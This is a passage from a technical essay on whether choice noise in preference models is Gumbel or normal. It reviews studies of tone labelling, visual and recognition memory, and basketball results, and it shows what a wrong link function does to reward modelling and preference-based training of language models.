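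The 60% is not the probability that the model is wrong, because every split reuses the same data. The test also becomes more sensitive as the group grows, so a small misfit present in every group may be detectable only in the larger ones. Both link functions fit the small groups well and the large groups badly, so the shape of the curve is probably not the main problem. A chatbot that is better at programming than at poetry has no single utility, and voters have different tastes. The researchers also kept the order of the two responses, so a preference for whichever response comes first would count as a deviation.

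Their basketball data, from games between the 12 National Basketball Association teams that had played most often since 2002, show a similar pattern. Both models fitted a few recent seasons, but the test increasingly rejected them as the researchers added earlier ones. Teams change their players, so one skill score can't describe a team for twenty years. The models fail because they treat that score as a fixed utility, and they would fail with any noise distribution.

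Even a perfect result on such a test wouldn't identify the noise, because Yellott showed that Gumbel-Max, Gumbel-Min and other distributions all give the same logistic curve for pairs. It is also hard to tell a logistic curve from a normal one using pairs alone. In the example with two probabilities of 2/3, Bradley-Terry predicts that people prefer C to A 80.0% of the time, and Case V predicts 80.6%. It would take about 41,000 comparisons of C with A to tell these apart, even if we knew the other two probabilities exactly.

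The test needs fewer comparisons when the pairs are more lopsided. If the two probabilities are 0.9, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%, and about 1,500 comparisons are enough. But a 1% misclick rate would then be as large as the difference we are looking for.

### Labelling the loudness of tones

An early experiment, reported in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (Kornbrot, 1978), compared models named after Luce and Thurstone. Two students labelled eight tones from 1 for the softest to 8 for the loudest. The tones were only half a decibel apart, so mistakes were common. In the neutral condition, the students earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 2 for any error. In the biased condition, they lost 9 points for an overestimate but only 1 for an underestimate. Each student labelled about 2,000 tones in the neutral condition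 and 2,400 or 3,200 in the biased one.

Luce's model for this task gives each response a bias and each pair of tones a similarity. The probability of a response is its bias times its similarity to the tone, divided by the total for all eight responses. In the Thurstone model, the listener divides the loudness scale into eight regions, and both the sensation and the boundaries fluctuate. If c(g) is the boundary above response g, the logistic version gives

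P(response is at most g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c(g) − u(i))))

where u(i) is the loudness of tone i. Both models have 14 free parameters. Kornbrot measured the misfit with a chi-squared statistic, which should be close to its degrees of freedom if the model is right:

| Condition and listener | Degrees of freedom | Luce's model | Logistic Thurstone | Normal Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, first listener | 30 | 56.9 | 36.7 | 40.4 |
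| Neutral, second listener | 21 | 52.6 | 29.1 | 31.6 |
| Biased, first listener | 23 | 289.0 | 21.9 | 32.1 |
| Biased, second listener | 20 | 245.5 | 19.6 | 15.5 |

Luce's model fails in every row, and by a very large margin when the payoffs are biased. Kornbrot argues that it fails because it has no natural way to represent the order of the tones and responses along a single scale. In the Thurstone model, a listener who wants to avoid overestimates can move the boundaries.

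The experiment was small but is convincing about labelling. It isn't evidence against Gumbel noise, because the logistic Thurstone model is exactly what results if the sensation and the boundaries both have Gumbel noise, since the difference between two such terms is logistic. Kornbrot makes the same point and adds that the logistic and normal versions are indistinguishable in practice. The listeners also never chose between tones. Luce's axiom for choices among options and his model for labels are separate assumptions, so the failure of one doesn't refute the other.

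### Remembering one object among several

Visual memory provides a more direct test, because an experimenter can add wrong answers to a list without changing how well people remember the right one. Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues (2023), in *How do people build up visual memory representations from sensory evidence?*, reasoned that the correct model should give the same estimate of memory strength for lists of any length. They compared two models in which people pick the most familiar option. The first has normal noise, and its measure of memory strength is d′, the average difference in familiarity between the right answer and a wrong one, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The second is the Boltzmann rule, and its measure is β, the difference in utility divided by the noise scale.

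In the first experiment, 30 students saw four coloured circles for one second. After a short delay, they had to pick the colour of one of the circles from 2, 4, 8 or 16 colours. Each student completed 500 trials. In the second, another 30 students saw five photographs of everyday objects in quick succession and then picked the one they had seen from 2, 4 or 8 objects, in 210 trials each. The researchers estimated d′ and β separately for each list length:

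| Number of options | d′, colours | β, colours | d′, objects | β, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.79 | 2.42 | 1.42 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 2.50 | 1.49 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 2.85 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 3.07 | – | – |

Both parameters rise with the number of options, but β rises more. Under the Boltzmann rule, people's memory would have to improve as the test became harder. When Robinson and colleagues required each model's parameter to stay the same across list lengths, normal noise fitted better in both experiments. Its average advantage in natural log likelihood was 3.1 per person for colours (a factor of about 22 in likelihood) and 0.9 for objects (about 2.5). When the parameters could vary with list length, the two models fitted equally well, so the normal model's better fit wasn't due to greater flexibility.

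The researchers also report that β varied more than d′ between conditions, with standard deviations of 0.55 against 0.21 for colours and 0.41 against 0.24 for objects. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference because β is larger on average. As a percentage of the mean, the standard deviation for colours was about 20% for β and 11% for d′, and for objects it was about 20% for β and 16% for d′.

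For objects, even the normal model may underestimate how accurately people choose from long lists. We can check this roughly by converting the average estimates back into accuracy. When choosing between two objects, people picked the right one about 85% of the time. The next table shows the accuracy each kind of noise would then predict for longer lists. In the column for unequal normal noise, the familiarity of studied objects has a standard deviation 25% higher than that of new ones, perhaps because people paid attention to some photographs and barely noticed others.

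| Number of objects | Accuracy implied by the estimates | Gumbel-Max | Normal, equal spread | Normal, unequal spread | Gumbel-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 65% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| 8 | 59% | 44% | 53% | 58% | 64% |

With eight objects, Gumbel-Max is furthest from the data and normal noise with unequal spread is closest. These averages can mislead, because a person with average β doesn't have average accuracy. Only a fit to each person's answers could rank the last three columns reliably. Robinson and colleagues compared only Gumbel-Max and normal noise with equal spread. Their result is good evidence against the Boltzmann rule in this task, but it doesn't establish that the noise is normal.

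They also conclude that people add up or average many sensory signals instead of relying on the strongest one. This is plausible but less certain, because normal noise can have other causes and the experiments didn't measure the signals.

Earlier and later studies have had mixed results. Treisman and Faulkner ran a similar test with sounds in 1985 and found that d′ fell and β rose as they added options. They favoured normal noise because a longer list of sounds is harder to remember, which could explain the fall in d′ but not the rise in β. Robinson and colleagues point out that this study had only six participants. Their own study removed the extra burden on memory by showing all the options on the screen.

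Oberauer reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. He combined several assumptions about how memory responds to similar items with several rules for choosing, and the best-fitting combination used softmax. Robinson and colleagues object that a good fit can reflect a model's flexibility, and they put more weight on whether its parameters stay constant when they should. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why softmax fitted better in Oberauer's data. The ranking of choice rules may depend on the assumption about similarity, which matters for colours but not for unrelated objects. Both experiments by Robinson and colleagues favour normal noise, including the one with unrelated objects.

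### Picking a studied item or a new one

Meyer-Grant, Kellen and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory*, argue that the noise in recognition memory is Gumbel-Min. They start from the same principle as Yellott's coffee, tea and milk example. If a list contains equal numbers of studied and new items, multiplying both by the same factor shouldn't change how often people pick correctly.

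The principle can't hold for both questions if the noise is the same. Suppose people judge every item by its familiarity. To find a studied item, they pick the most familiar one, and to find a new item, they pick the least familiar. With Gumbel-Min noise, picking the lowest follows the Boltzmann rule. With k studied and k new items, the probability of correctly picking a new one is

k × exp(−u(new)/s) / (k × exp(−u(new)/s) + k × exp(−u(studied)/s))

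and k cancels. When people look for a studied item, k doesn't cancel, and accuracy should rise with the length of the list. Gumbel-Max noise predicts the reverse. For people who are right 80% of the time with one item of each kind, the predictions are:

| Items on the screen | Question | Normal, equal spread | Normal, unequal spread | Gumbel-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 studied, 2 new | Pick a studied item | 85% | 87% | 89% |
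| 2 studied, 2 new | Pick a new item | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| 4 studied, 4 new | Pick a studied item | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| 4 studied, 4 new | Pick a new item | 89% | 84% | 80% |

Meyer-Grant and colleagues tested the principle in a new recognition experiment and report that it held. They then compared the Gumbel-Min model with a Gaussian model in several other tasks, including ranking, choosing from a list and rating confidence. They conclude that the Gumbel-Min model describes the judgements well with few parameters.

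Normal noise with equal spread predicts the same improvement for both questions, so a flat line for one of them is strong evidence against it. But normal noise with unequal spread, which memory researchers often use, gives predictions within four percentage points of Gumbel-Min's throughout the table. Distinguishing 80% from 84% takes about 900 choices, even if we know the 80% exactly. Gumbel-Min's main advantage is therefore that it explains the asymmetry between the questions without an extra parameter for the spread of studied items.

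Confidence ratings can test the same asymmetry without long lists. A person sees one item at a time and calls it "old" if its familiarity exceeds a threshold c. Set the noise scale to 1, and let new items have a utility of 0 and studied items a utility of g. Under Gumbel-Min noise, the chance of calling a studied item old (the hit rate) and the chance of calling a new item old (the false-alarm rate) are

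hit rate = exp(−exp(c − g)) and false-alarm rate = exp(−exp(c))

Combining the two gives

g = ln(−ln(false-alarm rate)) − ln(−ln(hit rate))

so one pair of rates is enough to calculate memory strength. With 80% hits and 20% false alarms, g is 1.98. If the same person becomes stricter, so that false alarms fall to 5%, hits should fall to 66%. Normal noise with equal spread predicts 52%. If the person becomes more lenient and false alarms rise to 50%, the predictions are 91% and 95%. Psychologists plot hits against false alarms for different thresholds in a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and Gumbel-Min noise makes this curve asymmetric. The guide *Using alternative signal distributions with the meta-d’ model*, for an R package called hmetad that analyses confidence, uses Gumbel-Min as its worked example.

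*A shift representable signal detection model of recognition memory* estimates the shape of the noise from the data rather than assuming it. The method uses only the order of the response rates, such as whether people call one kind of item "old" more often than another. In three experiments that varied, for example, how many times people studied an item and whether their attention was divided, the recovered distribution had a long left tail and looked roughly like Gumbel-Min.

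This is useful support because the model didn't assume a Gumbel shape. The method does assume that the noise has the same shape and spread for studied and new items, so it can't represent a normal model with unequal spreads. If the spreads do differ, the method has to fit the resulting asymmetry some other way, such as with a skewed distribution.

### Does the result hold for short-term memory?

Two studies tested whether visual working memory, which holds what people saw a few seconds ago, shows the same asymmetry. In *Are Recognition Decisions in Visual Working Memory Different...?*, participants memorized combinations of shapes and colours. They then saw lists of different lengths with equal numbers of studied and new items. Half the participants had to pick a studied item, and the other half a new one.

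Accuracy seemed to rise with list length for both questions, whereas Gumbel-Min predicts a rise only for studied items. The researchers call the results somewhat ambiguous and want to repeat the experiment without possible confounds. The results are weak evidence against Gumbel-Min and would also count against Gumbel-Max, which predicts no change for studied items.

*A Critical Test of Signal Detection Theory in Visual Working Memory* reports two larger experiments. In the first, 123 people viewed eight images and then made recognition judgements among varying numbers of options. Their choices satisfied the conditions that any random utility model imposes, even one with correlated noise, such as the condition that adding an option never makes people more likely to pick one that was already there. This supports utility plus noise in general but not a particular noise distribution. In the second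 experiment, 304 people picked either studied or new items, and the results were asymmetric in the same way as in long-term memory.

The two studies may not conflict, because unequal normal noise could explain both results. It predicts that accuracy rises for both questions but faster for studied items. A larger experiment with both questions and several list lengths could test this explanation.

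All these comparisons between questions assume that people use the same memory signal whether they look for old items or new ones. Meyer-Grant, Kellen and colleagues examine this assumption in *ROC Asymmetry and the Target-Probe Invariance Assumption in Recognition Memory*. When asked for a new item, people might look for signs of novelty instead of a lack of familiarity. The two questions would then involve different noise, and an asymmetry could come from the change of question rather than from skewed noise. Yellott's suggestion that the noise changes direction with the instruction raises the same uncertainty. Confidence ratings avoid it, because the question stays the same while the threshold changes.

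### From memory to preferences

Memory experiments have an advantage over preference studies because the experimenter knows which answers are correct. Any object the participant hasn't seen can serve as a wrong answer, and on average these objects should all seem equally unfamiliar. In preference studies of chatbot answers or landscapes, each option has its own unknown utility, so adding nine options means estimating nine more utilities.

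The noise in recognition and the noise in preferences may also come from different sources. Recognizing a photograph depends on a memory that may be strong, faint or missing, while someone comparing two chatbot answers can reread both and weigh accuracy against tone. There is no obvious reason for the two kinds of noise to have the same shape, so Gumbel-Min noise in recognition wouldn't imply Gumbel-Min noise in preferences.

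Memory experiments also don't completely isolate judgement noise. In the second experiment of Robinson and colleagues, for example, each new object appeared only once. Some objects look familiar to almost everyone, and this fixed difference between items counts as noise in the model, just as item misfit does in the residuals of a linear score model. Part of the apparent skew in recognition memory could therefore come from the items. Showing the same items again would help separate item differences from judgement noise, but would also make the new items familiar.

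Still, the memory results weaken the argument that the Boltzmann rule is a safe default for longer lists because it fits pairwise data. In the experiment with objects, softmax and normal noise both fitted the choices between two objects. A softmax model based only on those choices would have predicted 44% accuracy with eight objects, but actual accuracy was about 59%.

We could run the same kind of test on preferences with the word task of Martín-Urcelay and colleagues. We would show people one, two or four words from each of two groups, one slightly more positive than the other. Some people would pick the most positive word and others the least positive, and we would count how often they chose from the correct group. If the noise is Gumbel and changes direction with the question, as their algorithm assumes, accuracy should not change with list length for either question. If it is always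 Gumbel-Max, accuracy should rise with list length only for the least positive word. If it is normal, accuracy should rise for both questions, from 80% with one word from each group to 89% with four. About 280 choices at each of these two list lengths would usually be enough to detect this rise.

The words in each group would need to be closely matched, because differences between them would act as extra noise. People might also skim the longer lists. In the original study, each extra word added 0.6 seconds, which is enough time to read a word but perhaps not to consider it carefully. Skimming would lower accuracy on long lists and could hide the improvement expected under normal noise. To check for this, the experimenter could include some lists with an obvious answer and see whether people miss it more often when there are eight words.

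For chatbots, the closest evidence here is the leaderboard test by Makur and Singh, which examined the link function and whether the utilities were consistent. Testing the noise itself would require people to choose from three or more answers to the same prompt, with some answers removed for some participants. The answers would have to be worded differently enough to share little of their noise. Otherwise the odds between the remaining answers could change for the same reason as with the two buses, even if each answer's noise were exactly Gumbel.

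## How much does it matter if the noise is not Gumbel?

If we only want to know which option people prefer, the wrong noise shape usually matters little. It matters more for estimating how much better one option is, because the same lopsided split in choices implies different utility gaps under different noise shapes. Predictions are least reliable for lists of options longer than those in the data.

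### Putting options in order

In a random utility model where the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, people choose A over B more than half the time exactly when A has the higher utility. This holds for every increasing link function, so with enough direct comparisons we can rank the options without knowing the link function.

A Bradley-Terry fit also gets the order right in large samples if people compare every pair equally often. The fit makes each option's expected wins equal its actual wins, and options with higher utility win more often under any increasing link.

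The order can go wrong when some options are linked only through others. Suppose the noise is normal and people never compare A with B directly:

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Gap under a normal link | Gap under a logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 99.2% | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| D with C | 89.4% | 1.25 | 2.14 |
| B with D | 89.4% | 1.25 | 2.14 |

The two columns use different units, so utilities can be compared only within a column. The normal link puts B above C by 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.50, which makes B slightly better than A. The logistic link puts B above C by only 4.27, which makes A better than B. A Bradley-Terry fit would predict that 63% of people prefer A to B, but 54% actually prefer B. The reversal depends on one very lopsided comparison and two options of nearly equal utility.

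*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the correct order. This argument fits best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward, because any increasing transformation of the reward leaves the same answer with the highest reward.

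They therefore compare Bradley-Terry with a simpler method that ignores the pairing. It labels each answer as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. Across more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, the classifiers generally chose better answers, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

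The experiment used labels simulated with a logistic link, so Bradley-Terry had the correct link throughout and still often lost. This suggests that having the correct link is not the main factor in how well a reward model orders answers, but it doesn't show what happens when the noise has another shape.

### Measuring how much better an option is

The logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and the rescaled normal curve Φ(x/1.702), where Φ is the standard normal CDF, never differ by more than 0.0095. But where both curves are nearly flat, a small difference in probability corresponds to a large difference in utility. The next table gives the implied utility gaps with this scaling, in units of the noise scale s.

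| Share who prefer the better option | Gap under a logistic link | Gap under a normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.96 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.26 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 6.33 |

Suppose 99% of people prefer answer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. The gap between A and B is 4.2 times the gap between B and C under the logistic link, but 3.4 times under the normal link. Changing the units can't remove this difference, because it doesn't affect the ratio of the gaps.

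The difference between the logistic and normal links can change a decision. Suppose one system always gives answer B, and another gives A 21% of the time and C otherwise. If we set C's utility to 0 and B's to 1, A's utility is 5.2 under the logistic link and 4.4 under the normal one. The second system's average utility is then 1.09 under the logistic link, which is better than always getting B, but 0.93 under the normal link, which is worse.

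Predictions of rare choices differ even more. At a gap of 6, the logistic link predicts that about 1 person in 400 picks the worse option, while the normal link predicts about 1 in 4,700.

But sampling error is often a bigger problem than the choice of link. Sun and colleagues show that an error in an estimated probability p becomes an error in the reward gap roughly 1/(p × (1 − p)) times as large. The multiplier is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.99. If 99 out of 100 people prefer A to B, the estimated logistic gap of 4.60 has a standard error of about 1.0, which is larger than the 0.64 difference between the two links. Reducing the standard error to half that difference would take about 1,000 comparisons of the same pair.

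Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers with fairly similar rewards, which also reduces the effect of a wrong link. If D lies midway between A and B, and people prefer A to D and D to B 90% of the time each, the estimated gap between A and B is 4.39 under the logistic link and 4.36 under the normal one, so the choice of link barely affects it. The link would matter more if the gap were estimated from a single, extreme comparison of A with B.

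### Predicting choices from longer lists

A model can fit pairwise choices perfectly and still mispredict choices from a longer list. In the earlier example with ten options, the error was about nine percentage points. More pairwise data wouldn't reduce it.

*Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* is more reassuring about rankings, because its simulations with normal noise resembled its Gumbel results. It models an employer who sees a noisy ranking of one strong candidate and several equally weak ones, and who also knows which candidates already have jobs. Under both kinds of noise, the strong candidate is most likely to come first, and this becomes more likely as the noise shrinks.

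One of the paper's theorems also holds for both kinds of noise. The employer's best choice is always either the highest-ranked candidate with a job or the highest-ranked one without.

The results are more similar in pattern than in exact probabilities. The simulations set the Gumbel scale equal to the normal standard deviation, although a Gumbel distribution with s = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.28. When both are set to 1 and one of five candidates has a value 1 higher than the others, that candidate comes first 40% of the time under Gumbel noise and 49% under normal noise. Adjusting the Gumbel scale so that the pairwise probabilities match raises the Gumbel figure to 44%. The remaining difference matters for forecasting how often the best candidate comes first, though an employer deciding how to use a ranking might reasonably ignore it.

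### Training a language model on the wrong link

Developers usually don't let a language model pursue the learned reward without limit, because it could lose other abilities. They limit how far its policy, the probability it gives to each answer, can move from that of the original model. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Under such a limit, the best policy is

new probability of answer y ∝ original probability of y × exp(r(y)/T)

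where r(y) is the reward and T is set so that the policy just meets the limit. Unlike best-of-N sampling, this policy depends on the sizes of the reward gaps.

Assuming a logistic link when the noise is normal can do very little damage. Suppose a model answers two equally common prompts, each with a good and a bad answer that it initially gives equally often. People prefer the good answer 84% of the time on the first prompt and 99% on the second. With the correct link and T = 1, the trained model gives the good answer 73% and 91% of the time. With the logistic link and the same KL limit, it does so 71% and 92% of the time. The logistic link exaggerates the larger utility gap relative to the smaller one, so the model changes too much on the second prompt and too little on the first, but this loses only about 0.2% of the possible improvement in average utility.

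Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, studies larger errors and shows how to train a policy without assuming a link. The starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula above to read the reward from the policy itself. For two answers, the reward gap divided by T is

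t = ln(new/original probability of the first) − ln(new/original probability of the second)

DPO assumes that people prefer the first answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Kallus replaces this curve with an unknown increasing function and learns that function together with the policy.

This is possible because utility gaps must add up. If people prefer A to B and B to C with the same probability, the gap between A and C is twice each of the smaller gaps. The share of people who prefer A to C gives the link's value at that doubled gap. Kallus proves that with at least three possible answers and enough variety in the gaps, any other set of gaps that fits the choices must be a rescaled version of the true one. A function m that converts one set into the other must satisfy m(a + b) = m(a) + m(b), so it can only multiply by a constant. The KL limit then fixes the scale.

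Kallus proposes three methods:

- PSPO alternates between fitting the best increasing curve to the choices and improving the policy with that curve.
- OSPO estimates the curve by averaging the choices at similar values of t. Its design makes small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.
- RSPO avoids estimating the curve. It compares pairs of answers with other pairs, and trains the policy so that t tends to be higher where the first answer won than where it lost.

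All three are proven to approach the best policy as data accumulate, assuming that the model can represent that policy and that the same link applies to every comparison. For simple classes of policies, the guaranteed error of OSPO and RSPO shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n comparisons. For one more flexible class, it shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO. Halving it would then take 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO. These are worst-case limits, and PSPO has no guaranteed rate.

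In the main experiment, Kallus trained small neural networks on 1,000 simulated comparisons, with ten possible answers to each question, and repeated this 1,000 times. The link was

P(first preferred) = ½ × L(4 × (gap − k)) + ½ × L(4 × (gap + k))

where L is the logistic curve. It is as if something irrelevant favoured one answer by k in half of the comparisons and the other answer by k in the rest. With k = 0 the link is logistic. With k = 1.5, the largest value tested, people prefer the better answer 51% of the time at a gap of 0.5 and 94% at a gap of 2. A logistic link would make the second gap about 78 times the first, when it is really four times as large.

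All the methods performed well with k = 0. As k grew, DPO got worse, and so did RSPO, whose practical version still uses a logistic curve in its training objective. PSPO stayed roughly level, but OSPO performed best throughout.

A smaller test used the language model Qwen3-0.6B. Another model scored two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Kallus simulated preferences from the scores. DPO again deteriorated as the link moved away from logistic, and the new methods held up better, though PSPO and OSPO were noisy and RSPO was the most stable of the three. Kallus treats these results as qualitative because there were only four repetitions. Both experiments used simulated choices, so they show that a badly wrong link can hurt DPO, but not that real annotators have such a link.

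### Learning to act from comparisons

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a policy's results can vary from one attempt to the next. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, train a policy from comparisons of trajectories, which are records of what it did in one attempt. Each trajectory has a return, its total reward. Their method works as follows:

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
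2. Run the old and new policies and ask which results are better.
3. Repeat the comparison N times and take a majority vote.
4. Move the parameters in the random direction if the new policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

The method uses only the sign of the difference, so it doesn't need to convert a vote share into a gap. It assumes that the link is increasing, smooth and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero.

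A majority vote can still favour the wrong policy. Suppose one policy always earns a return of 1, while another earns 0 nine times out of ten and 20 otherwise. The second averages 2, but with a logistic link and s = 1, the first wins about 66% of comparisons between single trajectories. Zhang and Ying solve this in theory by having people compare batches of D trajectories by their average return. The smallest difference these comparisons can reliably detect shrinks roughly as 1/√D, but people may struggle to average a large batch.

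The paper proves that the policy approaches a point where no small change would improve it much, though it may not be the best policy overall. One part of the remaining error shrinks as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of comparisons per update, so halving that part takes 16 times as many comparisons.

The experiments used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and each update used one comparison between two trajectories. The simulated preferences followed either a logistic link or a linear one, in which the probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. The table gives the average return of the final policy. ZPG (an earlier method by the same authors), online DPO and the method with a reward model all assume a logistic link. The evolution strategy assumes no link.

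| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the linear link, ZPG's return fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3% and 2%. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

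A wrong link can't explain every drop in the table. The evolution strategy lost 22% on Hopper although it assumes no link, so the linear preferences may have been less informative there. The choice of method also mattered far more than the link. ZPG with the wrong link did much better than online DPO or the reward model with the right one.

### What the remedies cost

Normal noise is the simplest replacement for Gumbel noise. With pairs, only the curve changes, but with longer lists the choice probabilities no longer have a simple formula. Normal noise also makes the fit more sensitive to misclicks. If two answers differ by 8 noise scales and someone picks the worse one, that choice lowers the log-likelihood by 8.0 under the logistic link and 13.6 under the normal one. The normal fit therefore shrinks the estimated gap more after a single mistake.

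Fitting a separate noise scale for each rater, the remedy mentioned earlier for raters who differ in how careful they are, requires many judgments from each person. Even if we knew the utilities exactly and chose the most informative pairs, an estimate of a rater's noise scale from 20 comparisons would have a standard error of about a third of the scale's value. Reducing the error to a tenth of the scale's value would take more than 200 comparisons.

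When some raters are more careful than others, the model doesn't always need a separate noise scale for each rater. If the raters share the same utilities and judge the same mix of pairs, their pooled choice probabilities still follow a single increasing function of the difference in utility (the link). Estimating the link doesn't require identifying the careless raters, but it also doesn't solve the problem of raters who want different things.

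Noise that varies between items is harder to handle, because each pair may have its own link function. Kallus notes that if we assume only that the noise difference has a median of zero, we can generally learn from choices which option is better, but not the relative sizes of the gaps between options. A model that gives each item its own noise scale can recover more, but only if we assume a shape for the noise.

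*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer its own distribution of scores. As in a random utility model, the answer with the higher score wins, and independent Gumbel scores of equal scale give Bradley-Terry as a special case. For most other continuous distributions, the probability of winning has no simple formula, so the paper restricts scores to whole numbers from 1 to 9. The probability is then a sum over the 36 combinations in which the first score is higher.

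This model can represent an answer that some people love and others hate. When the researchers replaced its training objective with Bradley-Terry in the same 32-billion-parameter model, performance fell by 1.1% to 2.1% across their benchmarks. This modest advantage for the more flexible model provides little evidence about the shape of human noise, because the benchmarks mainly test whether the reward model picks the better answer.

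Estimating the link avoids choosing a noise shape but makes training more complicated. OSPO doesn't distinguish a reward from its exact opposite, so Kallus has to check afterwards whether higher values of t go with more wins. In the language-model test, the estimated link for both PSPO and OSPO included 5% of a logistic curve, because flat stretches would otherwise give the training algorithm no direction in which to improve.

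### When data are scarce

These drawbacks are a good reason to keep Gumbel noise as the default for small sets of pairwise comparisons. If people split 73 to 27 on a pair, it takes about 2,200 comparisons of that pair to bring the standard error down to the largest difference between the logistic and normal curves. Sun and colleagues point out that in reward modelling, people typically compare each answer only once. A flexible link could fit chance patterns in such data, while the logistic link has a fixed shape that doesn't need to be estimated.

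But a dataset can be large even if each pair appears only once. All the pairs share the same link, so 100,000 different comparisons may be enough to estimate its shape if the reward model is good. Bradley-Terry also isn't necessarily the best method when data is scarce. When Sun and colleagues varied the amount of data, the classifiers did better than Bradley-Terry at every size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

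The default is also harder to defend when a decision depends on a preference near 99% or on choices from a long list. A simple check is to refit the model with normal noise and see whether the decision changes. If a lopsided pair changes it, as with the risky system above, the analyst can add an answer of intermediate quality and ask people to compare it with each of the original two. If a long list changes it, the analyst needs to collect some choices from lists of that length.
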